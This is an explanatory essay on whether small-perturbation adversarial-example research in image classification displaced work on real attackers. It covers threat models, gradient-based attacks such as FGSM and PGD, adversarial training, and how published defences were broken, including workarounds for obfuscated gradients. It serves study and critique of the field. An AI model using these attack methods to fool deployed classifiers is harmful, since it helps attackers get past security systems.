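# How Convenient Formal Problems Displace Real Ones in AI Safety Research

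## What does it mean for a formalization to crowd out a problem?

AI safety research starts from worries that are hard to state exactly, for example that an attacker will fool a system, that a machine will resist shutdown, or that it will do damage while pursuing a harmless goal. Researchers often make progress by replacing the worry with a precise problem that they can prove theorems about, optimize or score. The precise problem is a *formalization*, and the worry it stands for is the *target problem*. Much of science works this way, usually without objection. A formalization *crowds out* the target problem when it takes attention and resources that the target problem needed, without a matching gain on the target.

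The best-documented candidate comes from adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner give two definitions of an "adversarial example" in the slides for their 2018 talk *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The broad definition covers all "inputs specifically crafted to fool a neural network", and they label it "Correct definition. Hard to formalize." The narrow definition covers only inputs x′ that the network misclassifies and that are less than a fixed distance ε from a given input x. They label it "Not complete. Easy to formalize."

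Most of the field worked on the narrow definition. Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term "adversarial example", called that definition a "toy game" in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* and said he preferred the broad one. His own example was a phone photo of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". He had looked for a strange setting that would fool the model, without altering any pixels.

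Goodfellow also explained why the narrow game has a distance limit. Scoring a classifier on an arbitrary picture requires someone to label the picture, and paying people to label every attack image is slow and expensive. If the attacker starts from a labelled photo of a cat and may change it only slightly, the result still shows a cat, so the original label still applies. The limit began as a cheap way to get labels, not as a description of what attackers do.

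### Norms, budgets and robust accuracy

A *threat model* states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a proposed defence needs one even when security is not the motive, because without it no experiment could prove the defence wrong. The 2018 slides give a good example: the system is robust against an attacker with "white-box" knowledge, meaning full access to the network's workings, when the L2 distortion is less than 5.

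"L2" is one of several norms, which are ways of measuring the size of a change. Take a picture from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes. It has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels each, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers, which researchers scale to run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255. An attacker's change, or perturbation, is another list δ of 3,072 numbers to add to the first. Two norms dominate the literature:

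- L-infinity is the largest single change: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ₃₀₇₂²)

The *budget* ε limits how much the attacker may change the image. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, each channel of each pixel may change by at most 8 steps out of 255, about 3% of its range, but all 3,072 channel values may change at once. If they all change by the full 8 steps, the L2 size of the change reaches its maximum of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018) derive this upper bound in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*.

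*RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for defences (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), sets the CIFAR-10 attack limits at 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2. Under the L2 limit, an attacker could shift one channel of one pixel by half its range, sixteen times what the L-infinity limit permits, or shift every channel of every pixel by a little over 2/255. Neither set of permitted changes contains the other, so a defence built for one may fail against the other. The 8/255 limit has become a convention, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still uses it as the default.

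Scores on these leaderboards measure *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Croce and colleagues note that computing this exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known, even for a network with a single layer. Researchers therefore estimate it by attacking the model. They work out which small change to the input would most increase the model's error, take a step in that direction, bring the image back within the budget if it has gone outside, and repeat. Images that the model still classifies correctly count as robust. A weak attack can miss changes that would cause errors, so the published number is an upper bound, and a defence can raise its score by disrupting the usual attacks without making the model any harder to fool.

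### Unsolved, untransferable, or in the way

People who complain about this research programme tend to run together three complaints that need different evidence.

One criticism of a formal problem is that it remains unsolved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 classifies 93.6% of untouched images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. Its accuracy falls to 75.28% under attack, so an attacker can still flip about a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right. In a 2024 talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini counted over nine thousand papers in ten years and "very limited progress" on what he called "one small problem". But progress on hard problems is often slow for a long time, and slow progress alone doesn't show whether a solution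 would have been worth having.

Another complaint is that a solution does not transfer. A neat demonstration uses MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and a well-known defence by Madry and colleagues that trains a network on attacked images. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) attacked the defended network under the norm it had trained on and under two others, including L0, which counts how many pixels have changed. For comparison, they attacked two undefended networks, one of which first rounds every pixel to pure black or pure white.

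| Accuracy under the strongest attacks tried | Undefended | Rounds pixels to black or white | Madry defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.1% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| L-infinity, budget 0.3 | 0% | 64% | 88% |
| L2, budget 1.5 | 8% | 3% | 35% |
| L0, budget 12 pixels | 19% | 38% | 0% |

The defence looks very strong under L-infinity, the norm it was trained for, but under L0 it does worse than no defence. The results in the rounding column suggest why. Nearly every MNIST pixel is black or white, so a shift of at most 0.3 cannot move it past the midpoint, and rounding undoes the attack. Galloway and colleagues found that the Madry network had learned to do much the same thing. Of the 32 filters in its first layer, all but three were close to zero, and those three did little more than scale each pixel and apply a threshold. This works very well against L-infinity attacks on MNIST, but it doesn't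 help against an attacker who turns a dozen pixels from black to white. Even the defence's lead under L-infinity depends partly on the choice of budget, since at 0.35 instead of 0.3 one of Schott and colleagues' own models would have come out well ahead.

Goodfellow had hoped that some simple method would do well both on the points that norms make measurable and on those nobody can measure. But by 2018 the best results came from methods that directly optimized the score, and he reported that defences "do not generalize out of the norm ball", the set of changes within the budget. The worry is still current. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, runs attacks under several norms on the ground that testing under a single norm hides worst-case failures.

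The remaining complaint, crowding out, does not follow from the other two. A formal problem can stay unsolved for decades without drawing any researchers away from the target problem, and even an elegantly solved one may have diverted everyone who might have worked on the target. Saying that a formalization crowded out its target means that more effort would have gone to the target if the convenient problem had been less attractive. This is a claim about a counterfactual, which no one can observe.

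The number of papers on a formal problem doesn't show how much work it drew away from the real one. Carlini kept a running list of papers on adversarial examples, which had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which announces a continuation of the list. That total covers the whole subject, attacks as well as defences, and doesn't show what the researchers would have done otherwise. They might have studied how criminals get past malware detectors. Or they might have entered the field because it offered a clean problem with a leaderboard, and would otherwise have worked on making image classifiers slightly more accurate. In that case the narrow definition took no work away from the target problem, and may even have brought in people who later moved towards it.

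### A wrong formalization, or too much of a sound one

Progress on a formalization counts as progress on the target only if someone can explain why. That explanation is the *bridging argument*. Carlini and colleagues give one for norm-bounded threat models, which they call "highly limited". They think a system that fails against small changes to its input will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks, so they consider work on small changes a useful exercise.

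Failing the small-change test is evidence of failure on the target, but passing it (or, more often, failing it by a slightly smaller margin) is only weak evidence of success. Croce and colleagues concede this when they call this kind of robustness necessary but not sufficient.

Some formalizations have no connection to the real problem. Carlini and colleagues mention malware detection, where an attacker can rewrite as much of a program as he likes provided it still does its damage. A rule that permits only small edits leaves out most of what he would try. Defences that succeed under such a rule are exact answers to the wrong question, which the statistician John Tukey warned against in 1962. Hand (2023) recalls that Tukey preferred an approximate answer to the right question, even if that question was vague.

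Small changes to images are a harder case, because the formalization did one job very well. In *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*, Catherine Olsson (posting as catherio, 2019) called them "a proof of concept". If a system is safe only as long as its classifier never makes an obvious mistake, a single tiny perturbation that causes one proves that the system is unsafe. This demonstration is sound, but it needed only a handful of papers. Goodfellow compared the problem to the fruit fly, which biologists study because it is convenient, not because flies themselves are a concern. Neither defence justifies the thousandth paper on the problem, or a paper that presents a one-point gain as better security. In a forum post under the same title, Olsson observed that researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized decision-makers, had run into similar confusion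 when they tried to explain why their work mattered.

The remedies also differ, because a wrong formalization needs a new definition, while fewer people should work on a sound one that no longer serves its main purpose. The second remedy is awkward to propose, since every paper on the formalization can be correct and too many people can still be working on it.

### What would count as evidence

Anyone who claims that a formal problem has crowded out a real one has to say which real problem they mean, and research on adversarial examples has several. Carlini and colleagues list three motives for this research. Some researchers want to stop real attackers. Others use an imaginary attacker to estimate the worst that could happen by chance. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, but a determined adversary might find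 it directly. A third group wants to measure how far machine vision is from human vision. For that group, the small-change problem is close to the real one, since people still recognize a cat after faint changes to the image that lead a model to label it guacamole. The charge of crowding out is strongest against work that claims to stop attackers.

With the target fixed, the charge needs support on four points:

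1. People knew about the target problem at the time and had some way of working on it.
2. The formalization took a large share of the effort available for both. A large number of papers is not enough.
3. Something connects the two, such as reviewers, benchmarks or funders that rewarded the formalization over the target, or a visible move of effort to the target once the formalization lost its appeal.
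4. The target gained little from the work, as shown by tests outside the formal problem.

The fourth point is the easiest to establish, and Schott and colleagues' table shows how to do it. Most accusations have little evidence for the third. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 industrial practitioners and found that all six of the most studied threat models apply somewhere in practice, but that research often gives the attacker information that real attackers seldom have. That is evidence of a poor fit, but a field can fit its target poorly without having displaced anything. Testimony from insiders is somewhat better evidence of displacement. In the slides for *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* (2022), Carlini, one of the field's most prolific members, asks "Who even is the adversary here?" and wishes for more attacks and defences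 on practical systems. He is well placed to know what his colleagues neglected, though he cannot know what they would have done instead.

Other fields have stronger evidence. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied what happened to areas of the life sciences when an eminent researcher died early. Such deaths have little to do with whether an area has run out of ideas, so they come close to a natural experiment. After a death, the researcher's collaborators published fewer papers in the area, while outsiders published more, by 8.6% on average in the working-paper version, which covered 452 deaths. An unusual share of the outsiders' papers became highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to enter the area while the researcher was alive. The study concerns dominant people rather than dominant problems, but its design would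 carry over. Researchers could look for a time when a formalization suddenly became less attractive, because a funder left or a benchmark was solved, and check whether work on the target increased.

Claims that one problem crowds out another can also be wrong. Critics of research on catastrophic AI risk have long said that it distracts from the harm AI does now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of that claim in three online experiments, which involved over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a Zurich digitalization initiative. Participants who read dramatic warnings about the future stayed just as alert to present problems, according to the University of Zurich's account of the 2025 study. But the experiments measured what people worry about. They are weaker evidence about research effort than about public opinion, because people can take on a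 new worry without dropping an old one, while a researcher who spends a year on one problem cannot spend that year on another.

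## How did small image perturbations become the standard problem, and how far did work on them get?

Attacks on classifiers are older than the small-perturbation problem, and the early ones had obvious victims. Spammers reworded messages to get past filters, and malware writers altered their files to get past scanners. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues disguised malicious PDF files using gradients, which are also used to train neural networks. The files still had to open and do their damage, which limited what an attacker could change.

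Most later papers do not start there. Carlini (2022) admits in *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"* that his most cited paper made the field look as if it had begun in 2014, because he hadn't read the earlier work. The research that became dominant grew out of curiosity about how neural networks behave.

### From blind spots to a distance limit

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to know what networks represent internally. Along the way they looked for the smallest change r that makes a network f give an image x a chosen wrong label l:

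minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel value of x + r between 0 and 1

Solving this exactly is hard, so they instead minimized a weighted sum, c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), which is low when the change is small and the network gives the wrong label l a high probability. They adjusted the weight c until the label flipped. This method worked on every image they tried. AlexNet, a leading photo classifier of the day, labelled a column of slightly altered pictures "ostrich".

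Random noise heavy enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left a classifier right 51% of the time, while tailored changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to 0%. Changes computed for one network also fooled others, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair. The paper, which Goodfellow co-wrote, named these inputs "adversarial examples", although it describes no attacker and presents them as blind spots in the network.

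Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation and a much cheaper attack. Suppose a model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the total by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 values and a budget of 8/255, that comes to about 96m. Shifting a single value adds about 0.03m. Many tiny changes add up to a large one, and neural networks are close enough to linear for the same trick to work on them:

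η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the model's error on image x with label y, θ is the model's parameters, and the gradient ∇ₓ shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the error. This fast gradient sign method needs one gradient calculation. With ε = 0.25, it caused a strong digit classifier to misclassify 89.4% of attacked digits. Training the same kind of model on an equal mix of clean and attacked digits cut the error rate on attacked digits to 17.9%. This adversarial training also made one of the networks slightly more accurate on clean digits, and much of the paper treats the method as a way to improve accuracy.

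Their reason for the limit differs from the one Goodfellow gave in 2018, which was that it made labels easy to get. An 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255, so no sensible classifier should react to a change that small. This is a good argument, but it only justifies a tiny budget. For the digits they allowed a quarter of the full range, for the separate reason that people could still read the digits. The later convention of 8/255 is eight times the step that the precision argument covers.

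Papers in these years often left "close" undefined or used odd measures of distance. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which Carlini wrote with his adviser David Wagner, gave attacks for all the common norms, and Carlini thinks this helped make those norms standard. In hindsight he considers the attack overbuilt. By default it ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent, with a further search to tune its settings, and a simpler attack soon replaced it.

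### Training against the attacker

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote attack and defence as a single problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. L is the loss, which grows as the network gets more wrong about the image. The attacker chooses the change δ, within the budget, that makes the loss as large as possible. The trainer chooses the network's parameters θ to make this worst-case loss small on average (E) over the images.

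Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. For CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 steps out of 255, it goes like this:

1. Start from a random point within the budget. If one channel of one pixel has the value 100, it may range from 92 to 108, and the attack might start it at 103.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to all 3,072 values.
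3. Move every value by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss. With α = 2 and a positive gradient, 103 becomes 105.
4. Clip any value that has left its range. After two more upward moves the value would be 109, so it goes back to 108.
5. Repeat from the second step. If the gradient has changed sign, the value comes down to 106.

In symbols, xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y))), where Π is the clipping. The attack uses only the sign of each gradient because an L-infinity budget limits each value separately, so changing one value doesn't reduce how much the others can change.

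*Adversarial training* runs this attack on each batch of training images and then trains the network on the altered images with their original labels. Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps on CIFAR-10, and ten are now common. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that such a training step takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

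Danskin's theorem gives the method some mathematical support. If the attack has found the true worst case, a small gradient descent step computed at that point also lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks violate the theorem's smoothness assumption and PGD only approximates the worst case, but the training worked anyway.

It is harder to establish whether PGD gets close to the worst case. A small inner maximum means that no permitted attack succeeds, but an attack that finds a high point on the loss surface cannot prove that there isn't a higher one. Mądry and colleagues' evidence was experimental. For a handful of images, they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points and found that it kept finishing at almost the same loss. They conjectured that no attack based on gradients would do much better, though they allowed that isolated higher peaks might exist.

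Their digit classifier kept 89.3% accuracy under attack with a perturbation budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack, a result they called "still far from satisfactory". They expected larger networks to close the gap, concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach", and published their models as a challenge for others to break.

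### A problem anyone could work on

The problem was appealing partly because one equation covered all the work. Its inner half defined an attack, its outer half defined a defence, and accuracy under the attack gave a score. CIFAR-10 and MNIST were free and small. Anyone who could train an image classifier already had the only difficult tool, since the attack uses the same gradient computation as training. Carlini's slides for *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* show the code for scoring an ordinary model and a defended one. The two versions differ in a single argument, where attacked test images replace the clean ones.

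Carlini came from computer security, and this surprised him. In his 2024 talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he explained that nobody can run gradient descent on a compiled C++ program to find its bugs, so people have to hunt for them one at a time. Of neural networks, he said, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." He claimed he could tell within two days whether any new defence against such attacks worked. He knew of no such test for the questions his audience of alignment researchers cared about. For example, he could not name a mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a chatbot gives instructions for a bomb and 0 otherwise.

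The problem is now so well specified that researchers use it to test AI agents. *MLS-Bench* (2026), which measures whether AI systems can invent better machine learning methods, includes L-infinity adversarial training as one of its tasks. The agent may change the loss and the attack used in training, but the datasets, network architectures and attacks used in the final evaluation are fixed. A program then measures the robust accuracy.

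### The record of broken defences

Researchers failed to test defences properly for years, although doing so was simple in principle. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial examples, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts. The next year, Athalye and colleagues carried out the most systematic early check, drawing on the thirteen defence papers accepted for 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They re-examined the nine whose defences were claimed, without proof, to withstand an attacker with full access to the network.

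Seven of the nine defences relied on *obfuscated gradients*, meaning that they made the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. One of them, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones followed by zeros, like the column in a thermometer. A slight change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The attacker can get around this by using the real encoding to classify the image but treating the encoding as a smooth function when calculating the gradient. Other defences randomized their inputs, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

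Six of the seven fell to between 0% and 9% accuracy within the limits their own papers had set, and the seventh fell to 55%. The other two defences the conference had accepted both used adversarial training. The one from Mądry and colleagues held at 47% against a strong attack on CIFAR-10, close to its published figure, and the other was weaker.

An *adaptive attack* is one designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Hardly any defence papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Even so, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke all thirteen of the recent top-conference defences it examined, usually reducing accuracy to that of a model without the defence. This required no new techniques. Many of the defence papers had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting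 it to the new one.

Carlini (2020) wrote in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that he was bothered by how similar the failures were. Every defence merely made gradients hard to follow, although its paper contained a long argument that it did not. He also estimated that each big conference was receiving fifty to a hundred defence papers, far more than the few people able to check them could review.

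The 2018 study covered every paper of its type at one conference, so seven out of nine is a real failure rate for those papers that year. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they tested, which shows that peer review and sincere self-testing were not enough to tell good defences from bad ones. But they chose the thirteen to illustrate a variety of ideas, so the result doesn't show that every defence of the period was worthless.

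By 2024 the field had guidelines, standard attacks and a decade of experience. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, took on Sabre, a defence by Diallo and Patras that had appeared at IEEE S&P, one of the top security conferences. Sabre filters each image before classifying it, and its paper reported that attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeded only 11% of the time. Carlini broke four successive versions of the code:

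- In the original, the test code swapped a good gradient for a poor approximation. Removing the swap took accuracy to 0%.
- Diallo and Patras then added a rounding step. A bug made its gradient point away from the adversarial examples, and one inserted function call raised the attack's success on CIFAR-10 to 100%.
- The third version rounded its inputs so coarsely that the gradient vanished. Carlini switched off one line while computing the attack and got 0% again.
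- In the fourth, the standard attack made the classifier *more* accurate. Carlini put a minus sign in front of the step size, so that the attack walked the other way, and accuracy fell to 4%.

The demonstration in Carlini's 2024 talk matches the last of these, though he doesn't name the defence there. The classifier gets 92% of clean images right and 100% of a sample under the attack supplied with it, but only 5% after a one-character change.

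Diallo and Patras replied that by "adaptive attacks" they had meant choosing the most effective of several existing attacks for each image, and that they had left attacks designed against their defence to future work. They also argued that a noise filter may well do better on noisier images. The security claim still fails, because a real attacker can design an attack against the defence. Reviewers' failure to spot a defence that did nothing, on the most studied problem in adversarial machine learning, is stronger evidence about the field than one bad paper.

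### AutoAttack, RobustBench and the slowdown

One response was to standardize the test so that defenders could not weaken it by choosing bad settings. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, which has no settings for the user to tune, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the earlier attacks failed to get misclassified. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, one looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and one uses no gradients.

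Tramèr and colleagues had insisted that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Croce and colleagues responded by restricting which models the RobustBench leaderboard accepts. They exclude models that have mostly zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimization procedure while classifying. They also flag results that look unreliable and invite outsiders to attack the entries by hand. These changes made the scores much more trustworthy, but they also narrowed the convenient problem further, because a defence now had to suit the standard test as well as the standard budget.

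With a common test, it is possible to follow the record on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Date | Robust accuracy | Main ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 45.8% (PGD, before AutoAttack) | Adversarial training |
| March 2021 | 66.56% | Larger network, extra data, better data augmentation |
| 2023 | 71.07% | Artificial training images, modified network |
| 2024 | 74% | 300 million artificial images, more computing power |
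| 2024 | 75.28% | Larger modified network |

The record rose by more than five points a year up to early 2021 and by about half that until 2024. In his talk, Carlini recalled that the early curve had made him optimistic, because a straight line through it would have reached roughly 90% by then. He described the later years as a plateau. "Slowdown" is fairer for the years up to 2024, but when Bunzel reviewed the leaderboard in July 2026, none of the 98 models in this category dated from after 2024, and the 75.28% entry was still on top. The leaderboard alone doesn't show whether progress stopped or people stopped submitting.

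The method changed little over this period. The best models of 2024 still used PGD inside a training loop, but with bigger networks and far more data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their 74% model on 300 million artificial pictures, compared with the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. That is a few per cent of the computation used to train the general-purpose language model Llama 7B, which took about 4 × 10²² operations by their rule of thumb. Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97% in 2025 with a different type of network (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*). Training their large model five times as long gained them 2.8 points. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, they reached 44.07%.

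Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted curves for how robust accuracy grows with network size, data and computing power. The curves flatten near 90%. Matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Forecasts this far beyond the data deserve some suspicion, and a better algorithm would change them. But they suggest that scaling up the 2017 method will not be enough to reach that level.

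The reason for the 90% is a flaw in the benchmark. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that people would also score only about 90% on the full attacked test set. In roughly one image in ten, the attack had changed the picture enough that the original label no longer fitted. The distance limit was meant to prevent this, but a limit of 8/255 doesn't quite do so when the attack targets a well-defended network. If the estimate is right, more than a third of the 74% model's remaining errors are on images whose labels are now wrong, and a model could get a perfect score only by reproducing those wrong labels.

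Even the best score is modest by security standards. In Carlini's slides, which credit the comparison to David Evans, a cipher whose attackers should succeed with probability 2⁻¹²⁸ counts as broken if they succeed with probability 2⁻¹²⁷, while a machine-learning defence counts as good if attackers beat it half the time. Defences also lower accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel's defended models were less accurate than undefended models of the same or similar design, by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100.

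Croce and colleagues counted more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples when the record stood at 66.56%. By the time of his talk, Carlini counted 9,000, and the record had risen by about eight points. He suggested that the problem may have been too hard, because it gives the attacker complete knowledge of the model and control over every pixel. He introduced himself to the alignment researchers as "the ghost of Christmas yet to come" and advised them to choose problems that don't require solving this one first.

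### Proofs in place of attacks

A defence that survives every attack tried so far may still fail against a better one. *Certified* defences avoid this problem by proving that no change to the image up to a certain size can alter the model's answer.

The best-known method for large networks is *randomized smoothing*, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in 2019. It works with any classifier. Add random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, record the classifier's answer, repeat this many thousands of times, and return the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability of the winning class and p_B that of the runner-up. The winner then cannot change under any perturbation whose L2 size is below

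R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes about 2.33. In the worst case, all the votes that don't go to the winner go to the runner-up, and the formula simplifies to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The shorter formula has a fairly intuitive proof. An attacker who shifts the image by δ also shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so most of the votes have to stay the same. The worst case is a classifier whose boundary is flat and perpendicular to the shift. Even then, the winner's share only falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). The argument doesn't depend on how the network works inside, so it applies to networks too large for other kinds of proof.

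The guaranteed radius depends on the noise level σ and the winner's share of the votes. With σ = 0.25 and 99% of the votes, the radius is 0.58, slightly more than RobustBench's L2 budget of 0.5. With 80%, it drops to 0.21. More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it also makes pictures harder for the network to recognize, which scatters the votes. The probabilities also have to be estimated by sampling, separately for each picture. If 100,000 noisy copies of a picture all get the same answer, one can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.99993, which caps the radius at about 3.8σ.

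The proof is also hard to extend to the budget that most of the field used, which allows L-infinity changes of up to 8/255. Such changes can have an L2 size of up to 1.74. With σ = 0.5 (noise with a standard deviation of half the full pixel range), the winning class would need about 99.97% of the votes for the proof to cover all of them.

A certified score is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, unlike a score under attack. Croce and colleagues left certified scores off their leaderboard because these bounds are often far below the true value. The leaderboard also bans random behaviour, which excludes smoothed classifiers. A certificate guarantees robustness only to changes that are small under the norm used in its theorem. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the "Shadow Attack" of Ghiasi and colleagues against certified defences, which makes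 changes that are large under that norm but hard to see. The altered image can then receive a certificate for the wrong label without contradicting the theorem. Five years later, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* found no defence that was scalable, provable and robust in practice for deployed systems that handle both images and text.

### What the field learned

The most useful product of this work may be knowledge of how to test a defence. Athalye and colleagues listed signs that a test is flawed: an attack with many steps does worse than one with a single step, an attacker with full access to the network does worse than one without it, or an attack sometimes fails even with no limit on how much it can change the image. Someone new to the field can apply these checks without understanding how the defence works.

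A language model can also spot signs of a flawed evaluation. For his paper on Sabre, Carlini gave GPT-4 a published checklist and screenshots of the defence's results and asked what looked wrong. It pointed to an accuracy of 92.66% at an L-infinity budget of 0.5. With that budget an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, so no classifier could do better than guessing. Diallo and Patras objected to using a language model to judge research and said that a given attack might fail to find the grey square. That is true, but the high accuracy then only shows that the attack failed, which is not evidence that the defence is secure. The checklist was useful here, and the reviewers should have caught the problem because they had the same checklist available.

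In his slides for *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini proposed that the field "Measure by how much we learn; not by how much robustness we gain." By that standard, even the broken defences had been useful. People learned about masked gradients from the defences of 2016, about how to choose an attack's objective and about attacks that transfer between networks from those of 2017, and about obfuscated gradients from those of 2018, but for 2019 he put only three question marks.

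Work on small perturbations also led to a discovery about networks in general. Ilyas and colleagues altered training images slightly so that a network misclassified each one, then relabelled each image with the network's wrong answer, so that every label looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these images still classified ordinary photographs far better than chance. The faint patterns that attacks exploit must therefore be real regularities that help predict the label, though people don't notice them. This also explains a puzzle from 2013. The same attack can fool two networks trained on different pictures because both can learn the same patterns.

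Adversarial training appears to push networks away from such patterns and towards features people use. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed in 2014 that the weights of their adversarially trained network were more localized and easier to interpret. Bartoldson and colleagues' human study also fits this explanation, since an attack often had to alter something people could see to fool their most robust model, and people then made mistakes too.

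## What did the small-perturbation problem leave out?

By 2018, dozens of papers were presenting defences against small perturbations as security research. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked whether any real attacker would follow the rules those papers assumed. Goodfellow, who had helped start this line of work, was one of the five authors. The criticism applied only to papers that claimed a security benefit, not to those that used perturbations to study how networks behave.

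### The rules that defence papers assumed

Many of the papers never stated their rules, so Gilmer and colleagues inferred them from how each paper tested its defence. Well over fifty papers turned out to share roughly the same game:

1. The defender commits to a model.
2. The attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data, such as a test photograph.
3. The attacker may add any change whose norm stays within the budget ε.
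4. The attacker wins if the model then gives a wrong answer (in some papers, one particular wrong answer).

The second and third rules are odd for a security problem. A spammer writes his own message rather than receiving a random one and editing it slightly. Gilmer and colleagues therefore sorted attackers by what they are free to submit, and looked for a real system that faces each kind.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
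|---|---|
| *Indistinguishable perturbation*: a given input, with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| *Content-preserving perturbation*: a given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| *Non-suspicious input*: anything that would look or sound real to a person | An advert with a hidden command for a voice assistant |
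| *Content-constrained input*: anything that carries a certain payload | Spam, malware |
| *Unconstrained input*: anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The boxing example shows that an attacker may need little subtlety. The viewers want him to succeed, and they will put up with a cropped picture or a film of somebody's television screen, both of which video pirates already use, as long as they can follow the fight.

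Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing example of the first kind of attacker, the one that comes closest to the standard rules. An attacker may well prefer a change that nobody can see, because he can deny it more easily or use it for longer. But if no invisible change works, he can make a visible one or start from a different picture. Five people did this search, and they called their own examples sketches. One good case would overturn their finding, but the defence papers hadn't supplied one. Those papers mentioned real systems only occasionally and hardly ever discussed them at length.

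Researchers who wanted to work on real attackers in 2018 already had examples to follow. Gilmer and colleagues point to older work on spam, malware and network intrusion that began from what attackers did. Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, for example, noticed that spammers were misspelling telltale words and built a filter that could cope with it, though it didn't stop every possible spammer.

### Stop signs, malware and faces

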